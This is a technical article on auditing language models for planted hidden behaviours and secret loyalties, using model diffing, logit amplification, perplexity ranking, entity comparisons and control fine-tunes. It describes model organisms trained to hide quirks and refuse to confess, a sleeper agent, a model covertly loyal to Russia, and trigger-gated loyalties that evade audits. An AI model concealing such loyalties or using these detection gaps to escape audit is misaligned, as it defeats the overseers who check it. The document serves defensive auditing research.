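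### Keeping the largest part of a weight change

For each weight matrix, the auditor computes $\Delta W = W^S - W^R$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this difference into a sum of simple components, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each component responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a method called rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest component of each matrix. The auditor adds it to the reference,

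$$W' = W^R + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top},$$

and questions the resulting model.

How much this discards depends on the stable rank, which measures how many components share the change:

$$\mathrm{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

If the components have strengths 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 110/100, or 1.1, and the first component accounts for 91% of the squared size of the change. With 16 equal strengths, the stable rank is 16, and the first component accounts for only about 6%.

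### AuditBench

The main test of rank truncation used *AuditBench*, a set of 56 model organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours between them. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some flatter every user or agree with users who are wrong. One is secretly loyal to Russia and subtly favours its geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another, Contextual Optimism, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

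The developers planted each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter, using either 40,000 synthetic documents or 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations. They then trained a second adapter to stop the model confessing. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The developers trained PRISM-4 on the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning for half of the models and, for the rest, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. They added the two adapters' weights to produce the final model.

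An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO to 51.3% on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning.

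For rank truncation, the experimenters asked each truncated model 15 general questions about its quirks and gave the answers to an agent, which again had ten guesses. The agent succeeded in 85–98% of cases for models trained on documents, but only 18–38% for models trained on transcripts.

The best of AuditBench's own tools had already reached 83–87% on document-trained models without a reference model. Part of the truncation experiment's gain may also come from its agent, since it used GPT-5 while AuditBench used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

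The experimenters' explanation is that the strongest component carries the planted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training against confession. In an adapter for Contextual Optimism, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, truncation can at best undo the training against confession. Before that training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%, so truncation could recover far fewer confessions from the transcript-trained models. Training on documents also ran for 5,000 steps, against 750 for transcripts, which may have made the planted change larger relative to the concealment.

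Lamerton and Roger also used transcripts to plant the loyalty in their model. An auditor who applies truncation to a model like theirs should probably test how it behaves towards the people or organizations it might be loyal to, rather than rely on confessions.

Contextual Optimism shows another difficulty, because the behaviour depends on a named organization. The full model answered a "private confession box" prompt with a generic remark about hedging. The truncated model's answer came closer, describing a suspected tendency to be too agreeable with users who had certain professional affiliations, but it mentioned only "a prestigious institution", not Anthropic. In AuditBench, making the model write the user's messages worked better. The generated messages included invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different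 AI companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both of which had supervised concealment training.

### When training changes several things

Each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour and one layer of concealment. The experimenters also tried truncation on a model with 52 planted biases, all supposedly preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The agent had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten biases. It identified none with one component per matrix, and three with either two or three components. It suspected that reward models were the common theme only when given three components.

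Ordinary post-training changes far more than 52 things, and singular components need not correspond to separate behaviours. Suppose training made two changes of equal strength, a loyalty $p\,a^{\top}$ and a new writing style $q\,b^{\top}$. Let all four vectors have length 1, let the inputs $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular, and let the outputs $p$ and $q$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Then

$$\Delta W = p\,a^{\top} + q\,b^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1^2 = 1.5, \quad \sigma_2^2 = 0.5, \qquad u_1 \propto p + q.$$

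The stable rank is 2/1.5, or 1.33, so the change looks concentrated, but the first component contains equal parts of the loyalty and the writing style. If the loyalty is much weaker than the style, truncation removes most of the loyalty. Keeping more components retains more of the loyalty along with more of the other changes.

Low-rank adapters make the problem even easier, because the sum of two rank-64 adapters has at most 128 components per matrix, while full fine-tuning can produce thousands. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would leave fewer changes to separate, but nobody appears to have tested truncation on such comparisons.

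Another method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, doesn't require choosing components. Researchers train an adapter on many fine-tuned models whose changes they know, until it can make a new fine-tuned model describe its own changes. So far they have demonstrated this only in two small settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned knowledge.

### Amplifying differences in output probabilities

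For outputs, the auditor can exaggerate whatever training changed while the suspect writes. At each step both models assign a probability to every possible next token $v$ in the context $c$, and the auditor samples from

$$\log p_\alpha(v \mid c) = \log p_S(v \mid c) + \alpha\bigl[\log p_S(v \mid c) - \log p_R(v \mid c)\bigr] + \text{const}.$$

Suppose the suspect model assigns a company's name a probability of 0.2% and the reference assigns it 0.05%. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the name's probability rises to about 0.8% with $\alpha = 1$ and about 11% with $\alpha = 3$.

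*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on a small Llama model. After fine-tuning on medical advice of which 5% was bad, the model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised that to once in 30. It also raised the rate at which a sleeper agent produced its planted phrase without the trigger, from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. Goodfire warns that the amplified rates don't measure how common a behaviour is in normal use.

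Setting $\alpha$ too high makes the text incoherent, and the right value varies between models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same $\alpha$ produces different shifts for different fine-tunes, and instead measures the shift by the KL divergence from the base model. An auditor who compares a suspect with a harmless fine-tune should therefore use the same divergence for both, rather than the same $\alpha$.

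Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the same formula to recover planted facts. They dropped the chat format, started from an empty prompt or a word such as "The", and set $\alpha = 1$. To keep the text plausible, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the suspect's most likely token. On 20 low-rank fine-tunes with false facts, 16 descriptions averaged at least 4 out of 5, a score that required specific names or numbers. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 under the same grading.

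The plausibility cutoff can hide a weak preference. In the example above, it would exclude the company name unless the most likely token had a probability of 2% or less. On a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the cutoff and doubling $\alpha$ raised the average grade from 3.49 to 4.36.

A name that keeps appearing in amplified outputs may be an accident of the training data, so it does not necessarily identify a principal. Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert, kept appearing in text from models trained on five unrelated topics because the language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name. She was in only 0.5% of the baking documents but 49% of the baking models' outputs.

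Adversarial decoding, the other method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies the contrast between the suspect and a reference. It is meant to expose relevant tokens that fine-tuning has made too unlikely for normal sampling to choose. It matched rank truncation on AuditBench. The auditor can also use a model with a safety prompt as a substitute reference. The paper calls it a black-box method, but the auditor needs output probabilities, which a public chat service may not provide.

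### Ranking what the suspect writes

Perplexity differencing leaves the suspect's text as it is and looks for passages that the reference finds surprising. The perplexity of a passage $y$ with $T$ tokens under model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_M(y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_M(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Bigr).$$

The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary text, has the suspect continue each for up to 100 tokens, and ranks the results by $\mathrm{PPL}_R(y) - \mathrm{PPL}_S(y)$, the perplexity under the reference minus the perplexity under the suspect. A passage with an average log-probability of −1 under the suspect and −3 under the reference has perplexities of 2.7 and 20.1, so it scores 17.4.

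The highest-ranked passages revealed the training for the vast majority of 76 model organisms, which ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On AuditBench, an agent with access to these passages averaged 73% success and came close to the maximum on document-trained models. The evidence was weak for the cat-loving model because cats appeared about as often as in normal text, though in one set-up the top-ranked passage described Qwen's text as reflecting "the personality and interests of cats".

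Reversing the two models' roles shows what the suspect avoids. The experimenters had the reference write the text and looked for passages to which the suspect assigned low probability. For the model loyal to Russia, several of these passages mentioned the United States. This is useful in a loyalty audit because a model may serve its principal partly by leaving information out.

In a further variation, neither model writes anything. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and record the 100 tokens whose scores training raised most at each position. They then count how often each token appears in these lists:

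$$s(v) = \sum_{n,t} \mathbf 1\bigl[v \text{ is among the 100 largest increases at position } t \text{ of text } n\bigr].$$

This method can reveal tokens that are still too unlikely for amplified sampling to choose. By default, it needs only 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution tested, up to two ordinary texts per training document. On a Llama model with the 52 biases, the top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. However, Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases, so they could match "Kotlin" to a bias about that programming language. An auditor without such a list who saw a company's name would know only that the company deserved a closer look.

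The choice of text still matters. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which related to a bias about answers in Spanish. Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens whose probabilities rose together, which separated baking from programming in a model trained on both. Such grouping could help when training has changed several things.

The simplest comparison uses a language model to describe differences between the two models' answers, without using output probabilities. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this kind of method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described differences more abstractly. It takes few resources as a first step, but it may miss a narrow loyalty that doesn't change the suspect model's ordinary answers.

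### Copying the difference into a small prefix

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tested an actual entity implant, a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They left the reference's weights frozen and gave it a learned prefix, called a cartridge, the size of a 16-token prompt. They trained the prefix $a$ to make the reference imitate the suspect on 5,000 unrelated instructions:

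$$\min_a\; \mathbb E_x\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_S(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p_{R,a}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

The prefix, trained to imitate the suspect, is too small to copy everything. The proposed explanation is that it learns the consistent shift towards Fanta but not the finer adjustments that kept the preference hidden on other topics. Petri, instructed to look for preferences, identified Fanta in 33% of sessions with the suspect and 100% with the copy. With a low-rank adapter trained the same way, the rate never exceeded 47%.

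Talaei and colleagues expect the method to work less well on preferences implanted through poisoned data or direct edits to the weights. They planted theirs by training the model to behave as if it had read a prompt, and the cartridge is much like a prompt.

### Which methods suit a full post-training run

Most of these results come from deliberately planted behaviours, often in low-rank adapters.

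| Method | Access to both models | Planted behaviours tested | Other post-training tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank truncation | Weights | AuditBench and the 52 biases, all in adapters | None known |
| Adversarial decoding | Output probabilities | AuditBench, all in adapters | None known |
| Amplification | Output probabilities | Bad advice, a backdoor, false facts | Reinforcement learning on OLMo 2 1B; Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
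| Perplexity differencing | Output probabilities | 76 model organisms | Qwen3-4B, base and chat versions |
| Diff Mining | Output probabilities | False facts and the 52 biases | None known |
| Cartridge | Output probabilities, plus the reference's weights | Preferences for Fanta and for owls | A mathematics stage after the owl preference |

Amplification is the method with the best evidence from ordinary training. Goodfire compared OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and during reinforcement learning. On one request for a hurtful remark, the original model refused all 50,000 times, while the fully trained version complied about once in 100 tries. After only 5% of the training, the model still always refused, but an amplified version of it complied about once in 25 tries. Anthropic also used amplification when it compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's output scores with those of earlier models, but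 neither company's test involved a loyalty.

The cartridge result is closer to an entity audit. After planting a preference for owls, Talaei and colleagues trained the model further on mathematics, which raised its test score from 68.5% to 78.5%. Petri still identified owls in 28 of 30 sessions with the copy. An auditor would face a larger version of this situation if someone planted a loyalty early in post-training.

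Perplexity differencing between the base and chat versions of Qwen3-4B turned up passages about Chinese law, regulation and politics. Other Qwen models didn't show the same pattern. The method can detect a shift related to a particular country after real post-training, but nobody had planted a loyalty for the experiment, and a content policy could explain the result.

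## Comparing how the two models treat each candidate entity

A general search for differences between two models may turn up a company's name, but it rarely shows whether training singled that company out. An auditor with candidates in mind can test this directly by checking whether the suspect model's treatment of one entity has changed more than its treatment of similar entities. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for a similar but comprehensive evaluation that would test a prioritised set of principals, with matched controls, in scenarios where the principals' interests are at stake.

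The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw up a list of candidate entities.
2. Choose several similar entities to compare with each candidate.
3. Put every name into the same sentences and the same decisions.
4. Run the suspect and the reference on all of these prompts, and record their activations and the probability of each choice.
5. Work out how far the suspect has moved from the reference for each entity, and subtract the average movement of the similar entities.

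With 25 candidates, four matches each and 200 prompts per name, each model has to process 25,000 short prompts. Neither model has to write answers, so this takes much less compute than holding thousands of conversations. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on a secretly loyal model, but several studies are relevant to parts of it.

### Candidates and their matches

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists the main candidate groups: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran; senior officials in the United States and allied countries; and the leaders of AI companies. A longer list would add technical staff with access to the training infrastructure. An auditor should probably also include owners and large investors, governments and political parties as institutions, and the rivals of every candidate. A model can serve a company by disparaging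 its competitors, so the largest difference between the two models might be in how they treat a competitor.

The matches should resemble the candidate in kind, country, size and role, and be about equally well known, because ordinary training can lead a model to treat famous and obscure names differently. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and then to recommend one. The typical answers to the two questions differed in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models typically named Nike but recommended Brooks.

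Parikh traced the difference in three families of open models that publish a checkpoint after each training stage. Preference training made the recommended brands 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to win against the famous ones, although the preference data hardly mentioned either. The training tended to favour brands that were less obvious choices for the base model. The correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23, but an auditor who compared a little-known company with household names could mistake this drift for hidden loyalty. The reference model's probability of naming an entity is a convenient measure of that entity's familiarity.

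The developer's own products and executives are especially hard to match. In Parikh's survey, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other developers' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did. A developer's chief executive is an obvious candidate, but the model may have innocent reasons to treat that person differently from every other chief executive.

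### Sentences, decisions and three measures

The auditor puts every entity into the same templates, such as "The committee then heard from ___". Words after the name don't affect the activation there, so the auditor should either put the context before the name or take the activation at the end of the prompt.

Giving both models the same text controls for many confounders. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) looks for traces of training data by running each sentence through two model families and subtracting one model's loss from the other's. This cancels the effects of fluency, length and topic to the extent that they are the same in both families. Differences in tokenization remain, but a suspect trained from the trusted checkpoint will normally use the same tokenizer.

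Each decision should give the model a real choice between an option that helps the entity and one that doesn't, such as awarding it a contract or reopening the bidding. Parikh started the model's reply with "I'd pick" and recorded the probability the model gave each brand. He showed each list in both orders, because base models favour whatever comes first.

It's best to compare the candidate and each of its matches with the same neutral alternative. If a prompt instead asks the model to choose between the candidate and a match, any gain for the candidate is also a loss for the match, so subtracting the match's change from the candidate's doubles the apparent effect.

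From $T$ prompts about entity $e$, the auditor can compute an average activation difference, a shift in favour and a shift in decisions:

$$\bar d_e = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(h^S(x_{t,e}) - h^R(x_{t,e})\bigr), \qquad f_e = g^{\top}\bar d_e, \qquad s_e = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(y^S_{t,e} - y^R_{t,e}\bigr).$$

The vector $\bar d_e$ shows how the model's representation of the entity has changed. The number $f_e$ is the component of that change along a unit vector $g$ that represents favour. To find $g$, the auditor can compare the reference's activations on texts that praise various unrelated entities with its activations on texts that criticise them. A goal direction could be found by comparing texts in which an assistant works for somebody's interests with texts in which it is impartial. Computing these directions from the reference prevents a loyalty in the suspect from influencing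 them.

The decision score $y$ is the log-odds of the option that helps the entity:

$$y = \log\frac{p(\text{helps } e)}{p(\text{does not help } e)}.$$

If the reference model chooses the helpful option 50% of the time and the suspect chooses it 60% of the time, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.41. This measure can detect a change too small to alter the model's most likely answer.

### Subtracting the shift of similar entities

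How strongly a model favours an entity mostly reflects that entity's reputation, so the auditor needs to measure how the preference changes between the trusted checkpoint and the suspect model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) shows how the level alone can mislead. In its experiment, models received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two names beside each. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, its answers favoured Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, over Google's Sundar Pichai on only 38% of items. When the same model was told that it was Gemini, Altman's share fell to 9%. Comparing the two conditions shows that the ChatGPT identity moved the answers a long way towards Altman, although the 38% figure alone looks like a preference for Pichai.

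The change is not enough either, because training can make a model more positive about everyone. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) observes that fine-tuning inevitably alters preferences for the entities tested, though neutral data alters them much less than biased data does. The auditor can remove a general drift by subtracting the average shift of the matched entities $M_c$ from the shift of the candidate $c$:

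$$E_c = s_c - \frac{1}{|M_c|}\sum_{m \in M_c} s_m.$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. The first subtraction compares the two models, and the second compares the candidate with its matches. The favour score works the same way. For the representation, the auditor should subtract the vectors before measuring the length of the result, because two entities can move equally far in different directions.

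In an invented example, the log-odds of choosing the helpful option rise by 0.30, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.29 for four matched companies, and by 0.45 for the candidate. The matches average 0.30, so the candidate's excess is 0.15. If the probability of choosing the helpful option started at 50%, the general drift would raise it to 57%, while the candidate's shift would raise it to 61%. Whether an excess of 0.15 is unusual depends on how much the excess varies among models without an implant, which can be measured with control fine-tunes.

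The auditor should test every entity on the list as the candidate, in case one of the matches is the real principal. Suppose the fourth match had shifted by 0.90 instead of 0.29. The average would be 0.45, and the candidate's excess would disappear. If the auditor used the median (0.315) instead, most of the excess would remain, and the fourth company would also stand out.

### Effects that spill over to the matches

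The subtraction is valid only if, without tampering, the model's treatment of the candidate would have changed in the same way as its treatment of the matched entities. It also requires that the implanted loyalty not affect how the model treats the matched entities, and there are reasons to doubt this.

Fine-tuning a model on one topic can change its attitudes on unrelated topics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both models' political views shifted substantially from the original model's. Their answers were usually similar and showed no clear liberal or conservative lean, although Terry had expected them to shift in opposite directions. Training a suspect model to favor one team could therefore also change how it treats politicians compared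 with the trusted checkpoint.

A loyalty might also spread to entities of the same kind. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers an attacker who tries to make a model loyal to Kim Jong Un and gets one that supports authoritarian regimes broadly. If Kim's matches were other authoritarian leaders, their scores would rise with his. A true effect of 0.40 on the candidate and 0.30 on the matches would leave an excess of only 0.10. According to the same essay, there is little evidence that loyalties spread like this, and the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models mostly stayed limited to one politician when the training included counterexamples.

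The auditor can guard against spillover by comparing each candidate with both close and distant matches. Close matches control better for ordinary drift, but distant ones are less likely to be affected by the loyalty. If the suspect model's treatment of authoritarian leaders as a group has shifted relative to its treatment of democratic ones, the group deserves a closer look even when no member stands out.

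### Knowing about an entity, liking it and acting for it

A large excess could mean that the suspect has learned more about the entity, that it now favours the entity, or that it acts to advance the entity's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* frames the interpretability question as whether the model gives an entity special status in guiding its actions, relative to controls, and warns that special status may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge.

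| What training changed | Likely effect on activations | Likely effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the entity | The representation moves, with no steady shift towards favour | Change where the new facts matter, in either direction |
| Liking | The representation moves towards favour | Help for the entity, by a similar amount whatever it stands to gain |
| Acting for the entity | Possibly a shift along a goal direction | More help when the entity has more to gain |

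Knowing more recent good news about an entity can make the suspect look biased toward it. If a company launched a successful product after the reference's training data ended, the suspect will probably recommend that company more often than the reference does. To control for this, the auditor can include the relevant facts in every prompt so that both models have them, or invent companies with identical records and give them the real names.

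A model's positive associations with an entity don't always lead it to favour that entity. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favour them when choosing applicants. In the models they tested themselves, self-preference did affect ratings. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to the job applicant or AI product aligned with the identity in the prompt, though often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

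Answers to direct questions about favourites also call for caution. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3 model gave Ronald Reagan's name in 30 of 384 answers after training on images selected to transfer a preference for him, compared with 16 and 17 after training on two neutral selections. The paper notes that answers to these fixed prompts are not evidence that the model's unrestricted political endorsements or persuasion changed.

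*LoyalLens*, a 2026 hackathon project that has had no peer review, tries to separate liking from acting with a regression. Its developers built small models with a loyalty to a fictional principal and gave them decisions with two options. They then fitted

$$y = \alpha + \beta m + \gamma c,$$

where $y$ is how much more log-probability the model gives to the option that favours the principal. The constant $\alpha$ measures liking, or valence, and the slope $\beta$ measures sensitivity to the principal's stakes. The project's README does not define $m$ and $c$. The natural reading is that $m$ is how much the principal stands to gain, and $c$ could be another feature of the decision, such as its cost to somebody else.

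An invented example shows why the slope is useful. Suppose the auditor has already subtracted the average for matched entities and held $c$ at zero.

| Principal's stake $m$ | Model that only likes the principal | Model that acts for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Both models have an average excess of 0.6, so the average doesn't distinguish them. The regression gives $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0$ for the first model, and $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for the second. The decisions have to vary $m$ and $c$ independently, because if every large gain for the principal came with a large loss for the user, we couldn't tell which one the model was responding to.

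The developers found that their models favoured the principal, but that what the principal stood to gain or lose was not a reason for their choices. A second model family gave the same result. The developers had therefore planted something closer to a simple bias than to a strategic loyalty. This may just reflect the training, if the example answers favoured the principal regardless of what was at stake.

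A harmless assistant may also lean further towards an option when it benefits a company more, so to suggest loyalty, the slope has to be steeper than the slope for matched entities or in a clean model. LoyalLens compares its loyal model with a control for this reason. A model acting cautiously for its principal might stay neutral until the stakes are very high. A straight line describes that pattern poorly, so the auditor should look at the highest-stakes decisions separately.

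### Whether a perfect probe has found the loyalty

LoyalLens also trained a linear probe to tell the loyal model's activations from those of the control. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It worked even on prompts that never mentioned the principal, but a probe trained for one principal did not work for another.

An obvious objection is that any two fine-tuned models can be told apart. A little arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose training shifts the activations by $\delta$ along some direction, and activations on different texts vary along it with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the values follow a normal distribution,

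$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of only 0.05 gives an AUROC above 0.999 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. Among thousands of directions there are usually some along which texts hardly differ, and a probe is free to use them. A perfect score can therefore come from a tiny change with no effect on behaviour.

Experiments support the objection. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained one probe to separate models with honest and dishonest training, and another to separate two adapters whose training had nothing to do with honesty. Both probes scored about 0.99 to 1.00. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* describes a detector whose recall fell from 89% to 2% when the comparison stayed within one model, because its probes had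 learned to identify the model. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly and passed a permutation test with $p < 0.0002$. Prompt format explained all of the separation, but the permutation test could not reveal this confound because it only tests whether a result is due to chance.

The LoyalLens developers reply that their two models had byte-identical training data except for about 120 answer tokens, so nothing else can cause the separation. This answers part of the objection well, because if the two runs also shared their random seed and data order, differences in topic, style or length of training cannot explain the result.

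Even though those 120 tokens caused the difference, the probe may be detecting something other than loyalty. Changing 120 tokens about something trivial, such as a favourite colour, would also produce two slightly different models, and a probe could probably separate them too. The failure to transfer doesn't show whether the probes detect loyalty, because we would expect it both if each loyalty had its own direction and if each probe had learned differences specific to one training run.

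The developers could train a pair of control models that differ in 120 irrelevant answer tokens and see whether a probe separates them as well as it separates the loyal model from its control. They could also retrain the loyal and control models with new random seeds and apply the old probe. If it still separated them, it would be detecting something that the loyalty produces each time.

Some evidence suggests it might. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), probes identified which of five hidden concepts a model had learned, across two training protocols and two data mixtures. However, the probes were trained on activations from every variant, so the result doesn't show that they would work on a new one. They also perfectly separated the unmodified model from all 20 fine-tuned ones.

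*Secret-loyalty model organisms*, a public collection from a hackathon, contains ten small loyal models, each with a matched control. Their principals are states, corporations, a political leader, an AI executive and ideologies. Its developers built the collection to test whether a probe works across principals of the same category. If probes never transfer, an auditor would have to build a loyal model for each candidate before testing for that loyalty, which might be feasible for 25 candidates but hardly for 2,000.

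In a real audit, the suspect and the reference differ by all the training in between, not by 120 tokens. A probe would almost certainly separate them, and the auditor would learn nothing from that. The auditor would learn more by testing whether the two models differ more around the candidate's name than around the names of matched entities.

### Other names, and principals missing from the list

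An entity can have several names, so when counting the model's answers, the auditor should add up the probabilities of all the common ones, as Parikh did. If "IBM" has a probability of 3% and "International Business Machines" 1%, the company's total is 4%. When the name is part of the prompt, it is better to test each name separately, because an implant trained on one may not respond equally to the others.

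The same goes for translations. A Russian politician's name has different tokens in Cyrillic than in English, and the model may have learned about the two forms from different sources. Each comparison should therefore stay within one language, with the matches translated too.

Indirect descriptions are a stronger test of whether the model's loyalty is tied to the entity itself or only to its name. The auditor can replace a company's name with a description of its products, headquarters or founder, and describe the comparison companies in equal detail. The auditor should first check that the model can name the entity from the description, since a failure to recognise it would look like a lack of favouritism.

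Descriptions also help to distinguish loyalty to a person from loyalty to an office. If a prompt says that somebody else has become president, a model loyal to the office should favour the new president, while a model loyal to the current president should still favour the same person.

If the principal is missing from the list, the procedure can at best find changes in how the suspect model treats similar entities. To make this less likely, the auditor can run a short version of the procedure on thousands of names from news and business directories, then run the full version on those with the most unusual results. The auditor can also add any name that appeared in the dictionaries or output comparisons.

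An open-ended search can also supply candidate names. Talaei and colleagues told their auditing agent that the model had a hidden preference, but not what it was. One set of instructions suggested asking quick questions on many topics, on the theory that a normal model gives varied answers while a biased one keeps returning to the same thing. A search succeeded only if the agent named the exact preference, so a vague answer about liking animals counted as a failure. A loyalty auditor needs the same precision, but casual questions are much less likely to bring up an unknown official or a shell company than a soft drink.

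### Conditions that the prompts do not meet

An average excess of 0.15 could come from a small tilt on every prompt or from a shift of 3.0 on one prompt in twenty. The second pattern suggests that the favour depends on a condition. The auditor should keep the result for each prompt, compare the candidate with its matches on that prompt, and look at what the most extreme cases have in common. These should include unusually low results, because some conditions may switch favour off instead of on.

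If a loyalty appears only under a certain condition and no prompt meets it, the comparison may show nothing. Lehr and colleagues accidentally found a harmless example. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's on 98% of items. Through the programming interface, which supplied no system prompt, this fell to 53%, close to chance. Adding one line that told the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%. An auditor who tested the model only without a system prompt would have concluded that it had no preference.

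In the discussion under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon suggests that an attacker could first teach the model a detailed fictional character who is loyal to the principal, and later train the model to act as that character. The loyalty might then depend on which identity the model adopts, which is a good reason to test the suspect both with the system prompts it gets in real use and with prompts that give it other identities.

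Other plausible conditions include the user's employer, nationality and political views, the language of the conversation, and whether the model can use tools. Six such features with four values each give 4,096 combinations. Testing 125 names with one prompt per combination would take 512,000 prompts for each model, which is expensive but possible. The auditor can start with the combinations in which the candidate would gain most from a loyal model.

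Varying the prompts will not reliably uncover a loyalty that activates only on a specific trigger, such as a password. According to its description, *sl-organism-a-7b* was released for a public detection challenge in which participants try to determine whether it has a covert behaviour that stays dormant outside a narrow, private trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that narrow loyalties that work through a direct association with a trigger may also be harder to detect inside the model. A list with no unusual entities is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no loyalty of this kind.

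## Building control fine-tunes to learn what normal variation looks like

In the invented example above, training raised the log-odds of a decision in one company's favour by 0.15 more than it did for similar companies. With only one suspect and one reference, the auditor can't tell whether 0.15 is a lot. Even without any loyalty, the excess might have been 0.05 or −0.10 if the developer had repeated the training with the examples in a different order.

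*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a mistake in research on training recipes, where people compare two scores as if rerunning a recipe would give the same score. When the experimenters repeated a low-rank fine-tune and changed only the random seed, scores on a 1,000-question test varied between runs by about twice the error usually quoted for a test of that size.

More test prompts don't solve this. If the excess $E_c$ varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and between prompts with $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, then measuring it on $T$ prompts gives a variance of

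$$\mathrm{Var}(E_c) = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{T}.$$

Extra prompts shrink only the second term. To estimate the first, the auditor needs more trained models.

A control fine-tune starts from the same trusted checkpoint as the suspect and goes through the same training, without the suspected implant. The auditor trains $K$ controls and measures the excess for every candidate entity in each. For each entity, the $K$ results are draws from the null distribution, which is the distribution of the excess when nobody has planted a loyalty. A single matched control, such as the one *LoyalLens* has for each loyal model, gives only one draw, which is too few to estimate the distribution's width.

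### What the controls should share with the suspect

The method assumes that, apart from the implant, the suspect and the controls are exchangeable. If the suspect is clean, shuffling the $K+1$ models must not change the probability of any set of scores. Someone who saw the scores without labels would then have a one in $K+1$ chance of picking out the suspect.

Each control should have the same starting checkpoint, training stages, learning rate, number of steps, data sources and data proportions as the suspect, because the developer chose these. Each should use a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any adapters. If the developer drew the suspect's training examples at random from a larger pool, each control should also use a new random draw. The auditor should use the same prompts, layer and matched entities for every model.

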